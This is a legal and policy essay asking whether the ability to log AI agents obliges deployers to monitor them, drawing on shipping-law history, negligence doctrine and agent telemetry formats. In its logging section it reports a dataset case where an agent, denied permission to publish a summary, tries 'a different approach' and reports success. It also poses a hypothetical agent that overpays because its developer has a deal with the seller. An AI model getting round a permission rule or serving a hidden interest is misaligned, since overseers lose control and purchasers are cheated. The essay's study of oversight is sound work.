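# Whether the ability to log AI agents gives deployers a duty to monitor them

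## AI agents, their logs and the argument for a duty to monitor

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, whereas a chatbot only returns text for a person to use. An organisation that runs an agent can record almost everything it does. Earlier shipowners and employers had no such record of the people who worked for them out of sight, and the law sometimes excused them, or capped their liability, when those people did harm. The question is whether the ability to record an AI agent now obliges the organisation to monitor it. Incidents in 2026, including the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, have made the question pressing.

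### What an AI agent is and who stands behind it

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead lists common features, including some independent planning and the ability to act over several steps towards a goal set by a user. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) uses the term for systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks "with only limited human involvement".

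In an AI agent, a language model receives standing instructions and a task, then requests a tool, such as a search of a supplier's catalogue. Ordinary software around the model, which *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls the harness, runs the search and returns the result to the model. The model then makes its next request, and the loop continues until the task ends. Because the requests and results pass through the harness, a few lines of code there can log them, which makes an AI agent much easier to record than a human employee.

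Organisations differ in how much they leave to the agent, and IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from most to least. At the first, a person directs and approves every step. At the second, the person and agent work together, and the agent needs approval at significant steps. At the third, it needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a preset amount. At the fourth, it needs no approval, and people at most audit its actions afterwards.

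Suppose a small firm uses an AI agent to do its purchasing. The agent compares prices, writes to suppliers, places orders and checks invoices. It takes 20,000 logged actions a day, roughly one every four seconds around the clock. An employee must approve orders above $250, and the rest go through without approval.

This agent has a developer, the company that built the model; a deployer, the firm that uses the agent for its own purposes; and a user, the person who types the request, here the office manager. The EU's AI Act calls the developer the "provider" and defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system "under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional (European Commission, *Article 3*). Someone whose agent buys the family groceries is therefore not a deployer under the Act. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) instead uses "deployer" for the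 platform company that offers an agent to its customers. The Act's sense is more useful for discussing a monitoring duty because it refers to the organisation that chose the task and granted the permissions. A deployer in this sense is one kind of principal, meaning a person or firm on whose behalf someone or something else acts.

### What the log of one task contains

Telemetry is data that a vehicle, device or program automatically sends about what it is doing. For AI agents, this is mainly a log of instructions, tool calls and results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a log format in *Monitoring*, a guide to its office agent Cowork. Suppose the purchasing agent uses that format and the office manager types, "Reorder toner for the second-floor printers, best price, under $400." The table below uses Anthropic's fields with invented values.

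| Entry | What the log holds |
|---|---|
| 1. Request | Time, the manager's email address, length of the request (68 characters); its text only if the firm has opted in |
| 2. Call to the model | Which model, amount of text in and out, 3.2 seconds, estimated cost |
| 3. Permission to search a catalogue | Accepted; source of the decision: the firm's settings |
| 4. Catalogue search | Succeeded, 1.8 seconds, 22,000 bytes returned; search terms only if the firm has opted in |
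| 5. Call to the model | As in entry 2 |
| 6. Permission to place an order | Accepted; source of the decision: a person, for this occasion |
| 7. Order | Succeeded, 0.9 seconds, 640 bytes returned; item and price only if the firm has opted in |

A shared identifier ties all seven entries to the manager's request. With the default settings, a reader would learn that a request led to a search and an order, and that a person approved the order, but not what the firm bought. If the firm opts in, the log also holds the text of the request and the details of the search and the order, with long values cut short. The format has a field for the size of the catalogue's response but none for its contents. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that finds the same item at $450 and at $425 and buys at the higher price because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. Without the catalogue's response,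 the log of that purchase could look the same as the log of an honest one.

Some of these gaps are deliberate. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a widely used open standard for software telemetry, advises against recording instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are sensitive and often large. Deployers can choose to record more. Anthropic lets firms that use its coding agent, Claude Code, export the full history of each conversation with the model, except for the extended thinking the model produces before it answers, which Anthropic always removes. Research tools record even more. The one in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) keeps the standing instructions, everything the model received before each call, every tool call and every change to files in the workspace, and it hides the logging extension from the agent. A deployer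 can therefore record nearly everything its agent reads and does, but may hold very little of it.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logs commonly keep inputs, results and timing, while fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions it acted under. They explain that the software can observe an action directly, but someone has to arrange for a reason or a permission to be recorded with it. Entry 6 above, for example, shows an acceptance, but not whether the manager was entitled to spend the money, which company policy allowed it, or who could still cancel the order.

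Shi and DiFranzo found the same imbalance when they examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37 of them, a checkpoint before a consequential action in 6, and a way to undo or repair the action in 2. They chose documents rich in technical detail, and one person did most of the coding. Companies may also have controls that they do not publish, so the counts measure what outsiders can see rather than how deployers behave.

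Engineers have proposed more detailed logs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes also recording the purpose that a human approved, the chain of authorisation and the outcome of each policy check. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample entry that links a tool call to the session, plan and permission behind it, so that an investigator could find every call that used a given permission after the plan changed. The first paper also reports that a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that the agent systems themselves cannot tamper with.

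### Logging, monitoring and intervention

Logging is recording an agent's actions, whether or not anyone reads the record. Monitoring is using people or software to examine the record for trouble. Intervention is stopping, correcting or reversing an action after trouble is noticed. People often call all three "oversight", but a firm can log without monitoring and monitor without intervening.

A deployer that only switches on an agent's log is not yet monitoring the agent. Anthropic tells administrators that Claude Code emits only a raw stream of events, and that the security software they connect to it has to spot anomalies and raise alerts. *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a dataset of logs from AI agents working on the code-hosting site GitHub, includes a case in which an agent tried to publish a summary with a particular command and a rule denied it permission. The agent's next message was "Let me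 use a different approach", and it then reported that it had published the summary. This could be a sensible workaround or an evasion of the rule. Finding out which would take an investigation, which won't happen if nobody reads the log.

A deployer can also monitor an agent without being able to intervene. Software might flag the toner order as a duplicate at six on a Friday evening, an hour before the supplier ships it, when the only person who can cancel orders is away until Monday. Shi and DiFranzo likewise write that a confirmation that appears after the payment "records consent too late". Some effects are hard to reverse however quickly someone responds. A programmer can restore an altered file but cannot recall a message that other people have read.

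A spending limit belongs to none of these categories, because it blocks an oversized order whether or not anyone has noticed anything. It is therefore an alternative to monitoring as a way of taking care.

### Negligence, vicarious liability and strict liability

A negligence claim requires duty, breach, causation and harm. Suppose the purchasing agent orders a corrosive cleaning fluid instead of the usual mild one, and a visitor to the firm burns a hand. The visitor must show that the firm owed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others, which is rarely in doubt for visitors. Breach means falling short of that care, and some American courts assess it with the Hand formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the expected loss it would avert. The phrase "duty to monitor" usually concerns breach, because the firm already owes reasonable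 care and the dispute is over whether that includes watching the agent. Even if it does, the claim can fail on causation if someone reading the log would not have noticed the wrong product in time. The harm must also be of a kind that the law compensates. This includes a burned hand but often excludes a supplier's lost profit, because common-law courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, and much of the harm a purchasing agent could do is financial.

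Vicarious liability makes a principal liable for a wrong that someone else commits while acting for it, even if the principal did nothing wrong. For example, an employer is liable when its delivery driver carelessly runs someone over on the job. The doctrine requires a wrongdoer other than the principal, and an AI agent is unlikely to count as one. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents in the legal sense. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential American summary of the common law, treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though its drafters added the words "at present" and several scholars disagree with them. Riedl and Desai add that a human agent who is authorised to spend $100 but spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50, whereas software cannot pay anything. If a program is merely an instrument, an injured person must usually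 prove that the firm itself was negligent, which makes what the firm should have monitored a central question in the case.

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Common-law courts have long applied it to people who keep wild animals or use explosives. A strictly liable deployer would owe the visitor damages even if a clerk had read every line of the log. The deployer would still have a reason to monitor, because it would have to pay for harm that monitoring could have prevented, but courts would not have to decide how much monitoring was enough.

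### The argument in four premises

The argument for a duty to monitor goes like this:

1. The law excused principals, or capped their liability, because they could not observe those acting for them or intervene.
2. When technology ended that inability, the law withdrew the excuse or asked for more care.
3. Deployers can observe their AI agents and stop them.
4. Whoever can observe and prevent harm at reasonable cost must do so.

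Therefore deployers must monitor their AI agents.

The argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4, which nearly imply the conclusion without the history. The history is there as evidence that courts and legislatures have accepted something like premise 4 before, but it supports that claim only under two conditions. First, the "because" in premise 1 must be correct. If lawmakers capped a shipowner's liability to encourage trade, for example, then a radio on the bridge did not remove the reason for the cap. Second, of the two outcomes in premise 2, the law must have asked for more care, because only those cases directly support a duty to monitor. A principal who merely loses an excuse returns to ordinary liability, which may require it to pay for harm without requiring it to watch anyone.

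Premise 3 is a claim about present technology. It combines seeing an action with stopping it, though the Friday evening order shows that one can be possible without the other. It also leaves out cost, while premise 4 applies only where the cost is reasonable. This omission matters for a firm with 20,000 agent actions a day. IMDA recommends continuous monitoring of agents but concedes that continuous human oversight of every workflow "becomes impractical at scale". Whether the firm can monitor at reasonable cost therefore depends largely on how well software can review the logs.

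Premise 4 is too broad as worded. Common-law courts generally impose no duty to rescue a stranger, even on a bystander who could do it easily, so the ability to prevent harm cannot by itself create a duty to do so. A deployer differs from a bystander because it chose the task, gave the agent its permissions and benefits from the work. A narrower principle, that those who start a risky activity must take reasonable steps to control it, covers deployers and is much closer to what courts already apply. It also requires less, because reasonable steps might include reading the log but might consist only of a spending limit and a list of approved suppliers.

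### Three readings of the conclusion

"Deployers must monitor" could mean that they must keep logs, read them, or act on what the logs show.

A duty to keep logs would require the purchasing firm to turn logging on, decide how much content to include and store the logs for some period. The logs would mainly be used after harm, when the injured visitor's lawyer or an insurer wants to know what happened. Deciding how much content to include is the difficult part. A metadata log would satisfy a loosely worded duty but would not even identify the cleaning fluid, while a full log, as Shi and DiFranzo warn, can expose workers' actions and private records to people who don't need to see them. This is the least demanding reading of the argument, since it requires only the ability to record.

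A duty to read the logs is a duty to monitor in the strict sense. Unlike a duty to keep logs, it raises the questions of whether software may do the reading, whether a sample is enough, and how soon the logs must be read. A clerk who read the log at the end of each month would be monitoring, but would learn of the corrosive fluid weeks after the accident. If the duty is meant to prevent harm, as in premise 4, the logs must be read in time to prevent it.

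A duty to act on what the logs show would require someone at the firm to have the authority and the means to pause the agent or cancel an order whenever the agent is working. This duty does not depend on a duty to read the logs. If an employee happened to open the log, saw the wrong fluid on order and did nothing, the firm would look careless even if no one had been required to check. If there were a duty to read, a court could also treat a firm that never looked as knowing what a careful reader would have found, which lawyers call constructive knowledge, and ask why it had not acted.

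## Liability exemptions for principals who could not see or intervene

Premise 1 depends mainly on the history of shipping. For most of the nineteenth century, a shipowner could not see what a crew was doing at sea or send it orders. Two rules from that century still protect owners when their crews make mistakes. The nautical fault exemption frees a carrier from liability for some damage to cargo, and the American Limitation of Liability Act of 1851 leaves an owner liable but caps what it must pay. If lawmakers adopted these rules because owners could not control their ships at sea, radio and satellites should have weakened the case for them.

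### The nautical fault exemption

The Hague Rules, a 1924 treaty, apply to goods shipped under a bill of lading, the document a carrier issues when it takes goods aboard. The carrier is the company that contracts to transport the goods, and is often the shipowner. Article IV(2)(a) frees the carrier from liability for loss that its master, crew or other servants cause through carelessness "in the navigation or in the management of the ship". If an officer runs a ship onto a charted reef and seawater ruins a cargo of coffee, the coffee's owner bears the loss. Under ordinary vicarious liability, the carrier would pay for its officer's mistake.

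A carrier is exempt from liability for the crew's errors in managing the ship, but not for careless handling of the cargo or for failing to take due care to make the ship seaworthy before it sails. *Nautical Fault* (Rochester, 2008) illustrates these distinctions with a lamp that scorches part of a cargo. If the lamp was already burning during loading and a crewman forgot to turn it off, the ship was unseaworthy when it sailed. If a crewman at sea mistook its switch for the deck light's, the error was in managing the ship, and the carrier is exempt. If he switched it on to inspect the cargo and left it burning, he mishandled the cargo, and the carrier is liable. An owner ashore could not have seen the lamp in either of the cases at sea, so lack of control cannot explain why the carrier is liable in only one of them.

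The exemption began in nineteenth-century bills of lading, where shipowners included clauses excusing themselves from liability for their crews' negligence and much else. In the Harter Act of 1893, Congress barred carriers from contracting out of their duty to look after the cargo, but it exempted a carrier that took due care to make its ship seaworthy from liability for errors in navigation or management. The Hague Rules contain much the same compromise, and the United States enacted them in its Carriage of Goods by Sea Act of 1936.

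### The cap in the 1851 Act

The 1851 Act covers collisions, injuries and deaths as well as damaged cargo. An owner that qualifies can limit its total liability to the value of the ship after the accident plus the pending freight (the charge for carrying the goods). If a ship is worth $10 million after a collision and has $1 million of freight to collect, the owner would pay at most $11 million even if the collision did $500 million of damage, although an additional fund can apply when people die. If the ship sinks in deep water, claimants may have almost nothing to share. Moller (2016), in *What the Heck is ‘Privity’?*, gives the example of the El Faro, an American cargo ship lost in 2015, and notes that the owner's hull insurance does not count towards the fund.

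The owner loses the cap if the fault was within its "privity or knowledge", which roughly means that it took part in the fault or knew about it. *Limitation of Liability* (Allen, 2000) describes how courts decide this. The claimants must first prove that negligence or an unseaworthy ship caused their loss. The owner must then prove that the fault occurred without its privity or knowledge. When the owner is a company, the court looks at managers with authority over the part of the business where the loss arose. The company can usually limit its liability if a competent officer steers carelessly, but it is liable in full if its managers sent the ship out with an untrained crew. For injuries and deaths on seagoing ships, the Act also treats the owner as knowing whatever the master knew at or before the start of the voyage.

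### Lack of control and the rival explanations

There is some direct evidence that lack of control mattered. Rochester cites an account of the Harter Act's drafting in which the drafters reasoned that owners should not be liable for how the crew navigated a ship, because owners often could not communicate with the ship after it sailed.

Carey (2026), in *Carriage of Goods and Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, and Rochester also explain the nautical fault exemption by quoting Sellers LJ, an English appeal judge, from *The Lady Gwendolen* (1965). He said that navigation was so much in the hands of the master and crew, and "so much out of the control of the owners", that an owner would fail to show it was free of personal fault only in exceptional cases. But the owner lost that case, which was about a cap on liability under a British statute similar to the 1851 Act and did not involve the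 cargo exemption.

Other explanations have at least as much support. Moller reports that, according to the legislative history, Congress passed the 1851 Act to encourage investment in American ships, which were expensive and earned thin profits. American owners had complained that their foreign competitors already had limited liability. Britain had limited owners' liability since 1734, after a court held shipowners personally liable for a master who stole a cargo of silver and gold. Those owners could hardly have stopped a theft at sea, but Rochester describes Parliament's aim as protecting the industry and encouraging investment. In 1861, the US Supreme Court similarly said that the American Act was meant to promote shipbuilding and put American shipping on an equal footing with Europe's.

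Competition also helps explain why such caps last. Allen writes that no country wants to be the first to expose its own shipowners to unlimited liability. Lord Denning, another English judge, said that limitation was "not a matter of justice" and was justified by convenience. Moller compares the cap to the limited liability of shareholders, who can lose only what they invested. Shareholders can now follow a company's affairs every day, but they have kept that protection because it exists to attract capital.

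The strongest rival explanation for the nautical fault exemption is that it was part of a bargain. At the conference that drafted the Hague Rules in 1921, Sir Norman Hill, who spoke for British carriers, said that shipowners had accepted the clauses cargo owners wanted on seaworthiness and the care of goods. In return, he asked for the navigation exemption, in the words that British bills of lading had long used. The cargo owners' representative agreed. Only four of the 44 delegates had political or diplomatic affiliations. Rochester found comparatively little discussion of the exemption in three years of conferences. Many ships carried radio by then, so if isolation at sea had been the main reason for the exemption, we might expect someone to have asked whether that reason still applied.

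Some defenders of the exemption argue instead that a crew that could drown and an owner that could lose its ship already have good reason to navigate carefully, so making the carrier pay for the cargo too would add little incentive. Michael Sturley, a maritime law scholar whose work Rochester discusses, objects that an owner weighs the cost of a precaution against what it stands to lose, so it may take too little care when the cargo is worth much more than the ship. Neither argument depends on whether the owner can see or contact the ship.

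Premise 1 is therefore only partly right. Lack of control was one reason for these protections, but so were the desire for investment, foreign competition and the bargain with cargo owners, and those reasons remained after ships acquired radios. The premise is strongest for the exception to the 1851 cap. A wish for investment explains why Congress capped owners' liability, but not why it denied the cap to owners who took part in a fault or knew of it. That condition makes sense only if an owner's ignorance mattered. The premise is weakest for the nautical fault exemption, which a carrier can use for its crew's mistakes even if its office was in contact with the ship throughout the voyage.

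### Treaties since ships became reachable

A 1968 protocol raised the amounts that carriers must pay under the Hague Rules but did not change the carriers' defences, so the amended Hague-Visby Rules still contain the exemption. The Hamburg Rules of 1978 and the Rotterdam Rules, which the United Nations adopted in 2008, dropped it. Under the Hamburg Rules, the carrier is liable for loss, damage or delay while the goods are in its charge unless it proves that it and its servants took every measure that could reasonably be required, though a different rule applies to fire.

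The Rotterdam Rules also extend the duty to take due care over seaworthiness to the whole voyage. Under the Hague Rules, that duty applies only before the voyage and at its beginning. This limit suits a time when owners could do little for a ship after it left. Here the drafters did ask more of carriers once carriers could reach their ships, as we would expect from premise 2.

But few trading nations have followed them. The Hamburg Rules have been in force since 1992 and apply in about 35 states, including Chile, Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria, but not in most of the largest trading nations. The Rotterdam Rules need twenty ratifications to take effect, but only a handful of states, including Spain, Cameroon and Benin, have ratified them. Britain still applies the Hague-Visby Rules, and the United States still applies its 1936 Act. Rochester reports estimates from 2003 and 2005 that 75 to 85 per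 cent of world trade moved under the Hague and Hague-Visby Rules. Carey writes in 2026 that neither newer treaty has replaced the older rules.

Critics of the exemption usually argue that radar, better charts and satellite communication have removed its original justification. Rochester replies that this was only the oldest of several justifications, and that the sea is still dangerous. In 2003 a Marseille court rejected a claim for a container lost overboard in a typhoon, reasoning that even experienced sailors with modern ships cannot be sure of withstanding such a storm. A satellite link would have let the owner follow that voyage, but it would not have made the storm less dangerous. An American court gave another reason for protecting decisions made on board when, in 1971, it excused an owner whose master had chosen a rougher route than necessary. The court reasoned that a course that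 looked sensible at the time may prove unwise only after the voyage.

### What owners must know under the 1851 Act

Better communications could matter more under the 1851 Act, because its cap on liability depends on what the owner knew. At first the courts required that knowledge to be actual, "not merely constructive", in the words of an earlier ruling quoted in *The North Star* (1925). The court in that case added that the failings the claimants cited to blame the owner probably existed on most passenger steamers, so accepting that argument would in practice abolish the cap for such ships.

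The Supreme Court took a stricter view in *The Linseed King* in 1932. As Allen explains, an owner could no longer keep the cap just by showing it had told its employees to follow safety rules. It also had to make sure that they did, or follow up with inquiries and inspections. Courts began to consider what an owner should have known as well as what it did know. This large step towards constructive knowledge required better management more than better equipment, so Premise 2 overstates technology's role in the change.

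Radar had a clearer effect in *The Lady Gwendolen*. According to a summary in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime cases, the ship, owned by the brewer Guinness, was steaming at full speed towards Liverpool in dense fog when it hit and sank an anchored vessel. The master was relying on radar but only glanced at it occasionally, and he admitted that without it he would have anchored outside the channel. The court refused to cap Guinness's liability, even though shipping was only a sideline for the company, because nobody from the board down had exercised effective control over how its masters navigated. The marine superintendent, who was responsible for the ships, had paid too little attention to how this master behaved in fog.

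Polsteam, a Polish company with about a hundred ships, kept its cap on liability in *The Garden City* (1982), although its vessel was travelling too fast in poor visibility while the master was off the bridge (Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, *The Garden City*). According to the newsletter, the judge found that senior managers had understood the danger of using radar in fog, had impressed it on their masters, and had taken reasonable steps to see that their ships navigated safely. Radar had made a new kind of carelessness possible, and the courts expected owners to manage it through instructions and supervision. The decision did not require anyone ashore to watch a voyage as it happened.

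Moller writes that tracking devices now show a ship's position, course and speed on a phone, and that an owner with email and satellite links can no longer plead that it was unable to give the master orders during the voyage. He concludes that technology has narrowed the liability cap so much that Congress need not repeal it. But he cites no judgment in which an owner lost the cap because it could have tracked its ship.

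Shipowners can lose the cap on their liability more easily if they join in decisions. In *Goodloe Marine v. Caillou Island Towing* (2023), an American court described how a tug's crew waited in a Florida port for good weather, in frequent contact with the company's safety manager in Louisiana. Both the crew and staff ashore checked the forecasts before the tug left. An owner this involved would struggle to claim that it knew nothing about the decision to sail. An article on Marine Link, a shipping news site, warns workboat owners that they may lose the cap if they learn of trouble as it happens and help decide what to do. It adds that it is an open question whether a dispatcher's knowledge would count as the owner's.

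This gives owners a reason not to watch their ships closely, because what they learn can disqualify them from the cap. Courts can weaken that incentive by asking what an owner should have known, as they did in *The Linseed King*. Any rule that depended on actual knowledge alone would give deployers the same reason to leave their agents' logs unread.

Regulators have dealt with the problem more directly. Since 2002, almost all seagoing merchant ships have had to comply with the International Safety Management Code, which requires each company to appoint a "designated person" ashore who monitors the safety of every ship and has direct access to top management. The code imposes a monitoring duty in the strict sense, so no court had to infer one from the existence of satellites. Some lawyers expected the code to end limitation of liability in the United States. Allen thought that possible but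 not certain. He argued that under general agency law, the company would be treated as knowing what the designated person actually knew, after a reasonable time to pass it on, but not everything that person should have known.

Some American owners have still limited their liability. The law firm Bullivant describes a case in which a vessel belonging to Omega Protein, a fishing company, hit a platform because its master made a mistake. The master was properly qualified and the company had taken reasonable care in hiring him, so the court held that the company had neither privity to nor knowledge of the error. In a survey that Allen cites, courts allowed limitation in 63 of the 166 cases that reached judgment between 1953 and 1996, or 38 per cent. Much of that period came before cheap satellite communication, so modern tracking cannot account for the high rate of refusals. Some lawyers attribute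 the refusals to judges' dislike of the Act.

Outside the United States, the law moved in the opposite direction from what premise 2 predicts. A 1976 convention, which much of the world has joined, raised the liability caps but made them very hard to break. A claimant must prove that the owner personally intended the loss, or acted recklessly while knowing that it would probably result. Owners no longer risk losing the cap because their managers should have known about a problem. The convention made what owners could have discovered less important even though they had gained the means to follow their ships.

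An English court applied this test in 2026 to the *Solong*, a container ship that had hit an anchored tanker in the North Sea at full speed the year before. In *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG & Anor v Samskip Multimodal*, the owners conceded that the captain had grossly failed to keep watch. The tanker's side argued that his navigation was dangerous and that managers ashore, including the designated person, probably knew of the problems. The court still let the owners limit their liability, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Permits Liabilities Limitation in Solong-Stena Immaculate 2025 Allision*. Under the 1851 Act, proof that senior managers knew of a captain's dangerous habits could have been enough to deny the owners that limit.

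### The Dali litigation

The largest recent American test of the cap has not settled whether it applies. On 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* struck Baltimore's Key Bridge while leaving port, and the bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers and blocking a major shipping channel. In April, the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to cap their liability at about $43.7 million under the 1851 Act.

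Synergy's position was unusual because the Act protects owners and those who stand in an owner's place. *Without Limits*, a commentary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, explains that a manager may qualify if it had "dominion and control" over the ship, and that the claimants asked the court to rule that Synergy did not. A manager must therefore show a high degree of control to qualify for the liability cap, and then show that the fault was outside its privity or knowledge. Requiring both would make little sense if lack of control were the whole reason for the cap.

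The court planned to try the limitation issues first, but most of the 54 claims were settled or otherwise ended before the trial began. The Maritime Executive's *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle* (2026) reports settlements of $2.25 billion with the State of Maryland, $100 million with the federal government, and undisclosed amounts with the families of the dead workers. The Maryland settlement alone was more than fifty times the cap the companies had asked for. The companies may have doubted that the court would apply the cap, but they had other reasons to settle, including a criminal investigation. None of the civil settlements contains an admission of wrongdoing. The federal settlement is weaker evidence that the companies doubted the cap, because the Act does not limit claims for removing a wreck.

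On 1 June 2026 Judge James Bredar postponed the trial indefinitely. The remaining parties had all agreed to the delay, partly so that the court could first decide whether the claims for purely economic loss were valid. Baltimore's lawyers also wanted the delay because federal prosecutors had charged Synergy and one of its port superintendents over the ship's operation, and the city argued that a conviction would prove that the companies could not use the Act. Later in June the chief engineer admitted criminal conduct in a deferred prosecution agreement (Schuler, *Dali Chief Engineer Admits Criminal Conduct in Baltimore Bridge Allision*, 2026). On 31 July two Synergy companies pleaded not guilty (WCBM, *Key Bridge collapse*, 2026).

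On 25 August, the judge dismissed most of the remaining economic claims under *Robins Dry Dock*, a 1927 Supreme Court decision that generally prevents people from recovering economic losses when the negligence damaged someone else's property. Longshoremen who lost work and businesses that lost trade could not recover because they did not own the bridge. *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (Simpson, 2026) reports that the city can still pursue its claim for a damaged water main and the county its claim for waterways and shorelines, and that four cargo claims also survive. The ruling did not decide whether Grace Ocean or Synergy could limit its liability, so the case does not settle how much a modern owner's shore staff must know before the owner loses the cap.

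### Independent contractors

On land, the independent-contractor rule ties liability to control more directly. A principal's vicarious liability for its employees does not generally extend to its contractors. If the purchasing firm hires a courier company and a courier knocks down a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the courier company but usually not the purchasing firm, because the firm chose the destination and left the driving to the couriers. In deciding whether someone is a contractor or an employee, courts give great weight to the principal's right to control how the person does the work.

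There are exceptions. Allen notes that a principal may be liable if it chose the contractor carelessly, or if the law does not let it delegate the duty in question. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, another summary of American common law, adds that a principal that keeps control over part of the work must use that control with reasonable care. This duty is close to premise 4, but it extends only as far as the control the principal keeps.

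Technology could let a principal see everything a contractor does without ending the principal's exemption from liability, because observing work is different from controlling it. A firm that hires a courier would not become liable for the driving merely because it could follow the van on a map. If the firm began to set the driver's route, speed and working methods, a court might treat the driver as its employee. Another justification for the exemption, unrelated to control, is that a contractor is a separate business that can buy insurance and pay for the harm it causes.

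The rule suits AI agents badly on both counts. A deployer writes the agent's instructions, sets its permissions and can usually shut it down, which is more control than most people have over a courier company. The agent also has no money or insurance to compensate anyone.

### Uncrewed ships

Carey thinks the nautical fault exemption is unlikely to cover software that navigates a ship with no crew. The exemption applies to mistakes by a master, mariner, pilot or servant of the carrier, and software is none of these unless the law gives it legal personality. She would treat the software's mistake as a system failure, which might mean that the ship was unseaworthy or had a latent defect, meaning one that reasonable care would not have revealed. The carrier could then escape liability only by showing that it had taken proper care over the system or that the defect was latent.

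Sir Nigel Teare, a former English Admiralty judge, has suggested a different answer, which distinguishes a defect in the software from a mistake by the AI itself. A defect would make the ship unseaworthy, though the owner would be at fault only if it could and should have found the defect before the voyage. A mistake by the AI might count as negligent navigation, just as if the officer on watch had made it, and the carrier could then claim the exemption. Carey expects this to be controversial, partly because another scholar has called the exemption an "unprincipled anachronism". Teare's approach would let a carrier escape liability because its AI had erred, which is at odds with California's recent law against pleading an AI's autonomy as a defence.

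The exemption would apply more easily to a human who steers the ship from an office ashore. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, has said that every autonomous ship must have a human master, who may be on land and may be responsible for several ships at once. Carey concludes that the exemption could cover navigational mistakes by a master on land. A carrier might then avoid liability even though the master was in constant contact with the ship and working in the carrier's own building.

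The result could be different if the carrier hired another company to run the control centre. Soyer, Tettenborn and Leloudas, whose study Carey discusses, think that such a company might owe cargo owners its own duty of care, and Carey adds that it could be liable without the Hague defences. A cargo owner whose goods were lost through an operator's mistake could then recover from that company but not from the carrier.

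## Radio and the difference between carrying equipment and using it

*The T.J. Hooper*, a case about two tugs without working radios, is the best-known American example of new technology leading the law to require more care, as in premise 2. Lawyers usually cite it to show that a business may have to adopt a new safety device before its competitors do. For a monitoring duty, it matters more whether the tugs' owner had to buy the radios, keep them working, or make sure that somebody listened to them.

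### The loss of two barges

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for New York and New England, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. By noon the next day they were in a gale off New Jersey. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and both barges sank on 10 March after their crews got off.

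Four other tugs had left Virginia the same afternoon, each also with three loaded barges, and all four put in at the breakwater. Three of their masters testified that they had heard forecasts by radio. The government station at Arlington had predicted that the wind would shift to the east and southeast and increase. Two of the three also admitted that seeing other tugs go in had influenced them. In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.*, the trial judge, Coxe, concluded that none of the three would have stopped without the radio reports.

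The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* heard no forecasts. Each had brought his own radio, but the *Hooper*'s was practically useless and the *Montrose*'s was a homemade set in poor order. The *Montrose*'s master said he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecasts. The *Hooper*'s master said he would "quite likely" have done so, though he later qualified this.

Coxe held the tugs unseaworthy for lack of effective radios and refused to limit their owner's liability. The barges were unseaworthy too, because they leaked and their pumps failed, so the tug owner had to pay only half the value of the lost barges. The appeal court upheld the decision in an opinion by Learned Hand, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932).

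### Two findings on custom

The tug owner argued that it had no duty to carry a radio receiver. Coxe rejected this, relying mainly on custom. One master had testified that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs had radios, and Coxe found that their use amounted "almost to a universal practice". He acknowledged that many of the sets belonged to the masters, including those on three of the tugs that took shelter, but held that the owner should have supplied a working set.

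Hand looked instead at what owners supplied and found that only one company equipped its tugs with radios. The others, at most, relied on their crews to bring them. He therefore could not say that the owner had fallen below a general custom. He held that common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care but never defines it, because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts decide what care requires, and some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

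The facts did not call for so strong a rule. Hand added that there was no custom either way, since some tugs had receivers and some did not, and that a court could at least side with those who had thought them necessary. Later accounts often omit this. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a proposal about advanced AI, describes going without a receiver as common practice, and Hurwitz and Lu's *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026) also describes the custom as not having radios. Neither judge found such a custom. The case is good authority against a deployer that doesn't read its logs and argues that many others don't either, but the court did not have to condemn a universal practice in the industry.

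Custom and published standards still count as evidence. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported American cases about technology and found that following a standard almost never settled liability, and that departing from one was rarely enough to establish liability. They expect courts to use early AI standards mainly as evidence of what was feasible. IMDA's recommendation of continuous monitoring might therefore help an injured visitor show that the purchasing firm could have monitored its agent, without proving that the firm had a duty to do so.

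Hand's reasoning can also apply to the decision to use AI at all. According to a legal statement that the English judge Sir Geoffrey Vos unveiled in 2026, a lawyer could be liable for not using AI on a task when a reasonably careful professional would have, the Law Gazette reports.

### What the owner had to provide

Hand had practical reasons for requiring a receiver. It cost little and was reasonably reliable if someone maintained it. It gave the master two official forecasts a day that he could get no other way. Tugs towing heavy barges strung out over half a mile had little power to manoeuvre, so they needed to hear of bad weather early. A master who heard the forecast could turn into the harbour at once.

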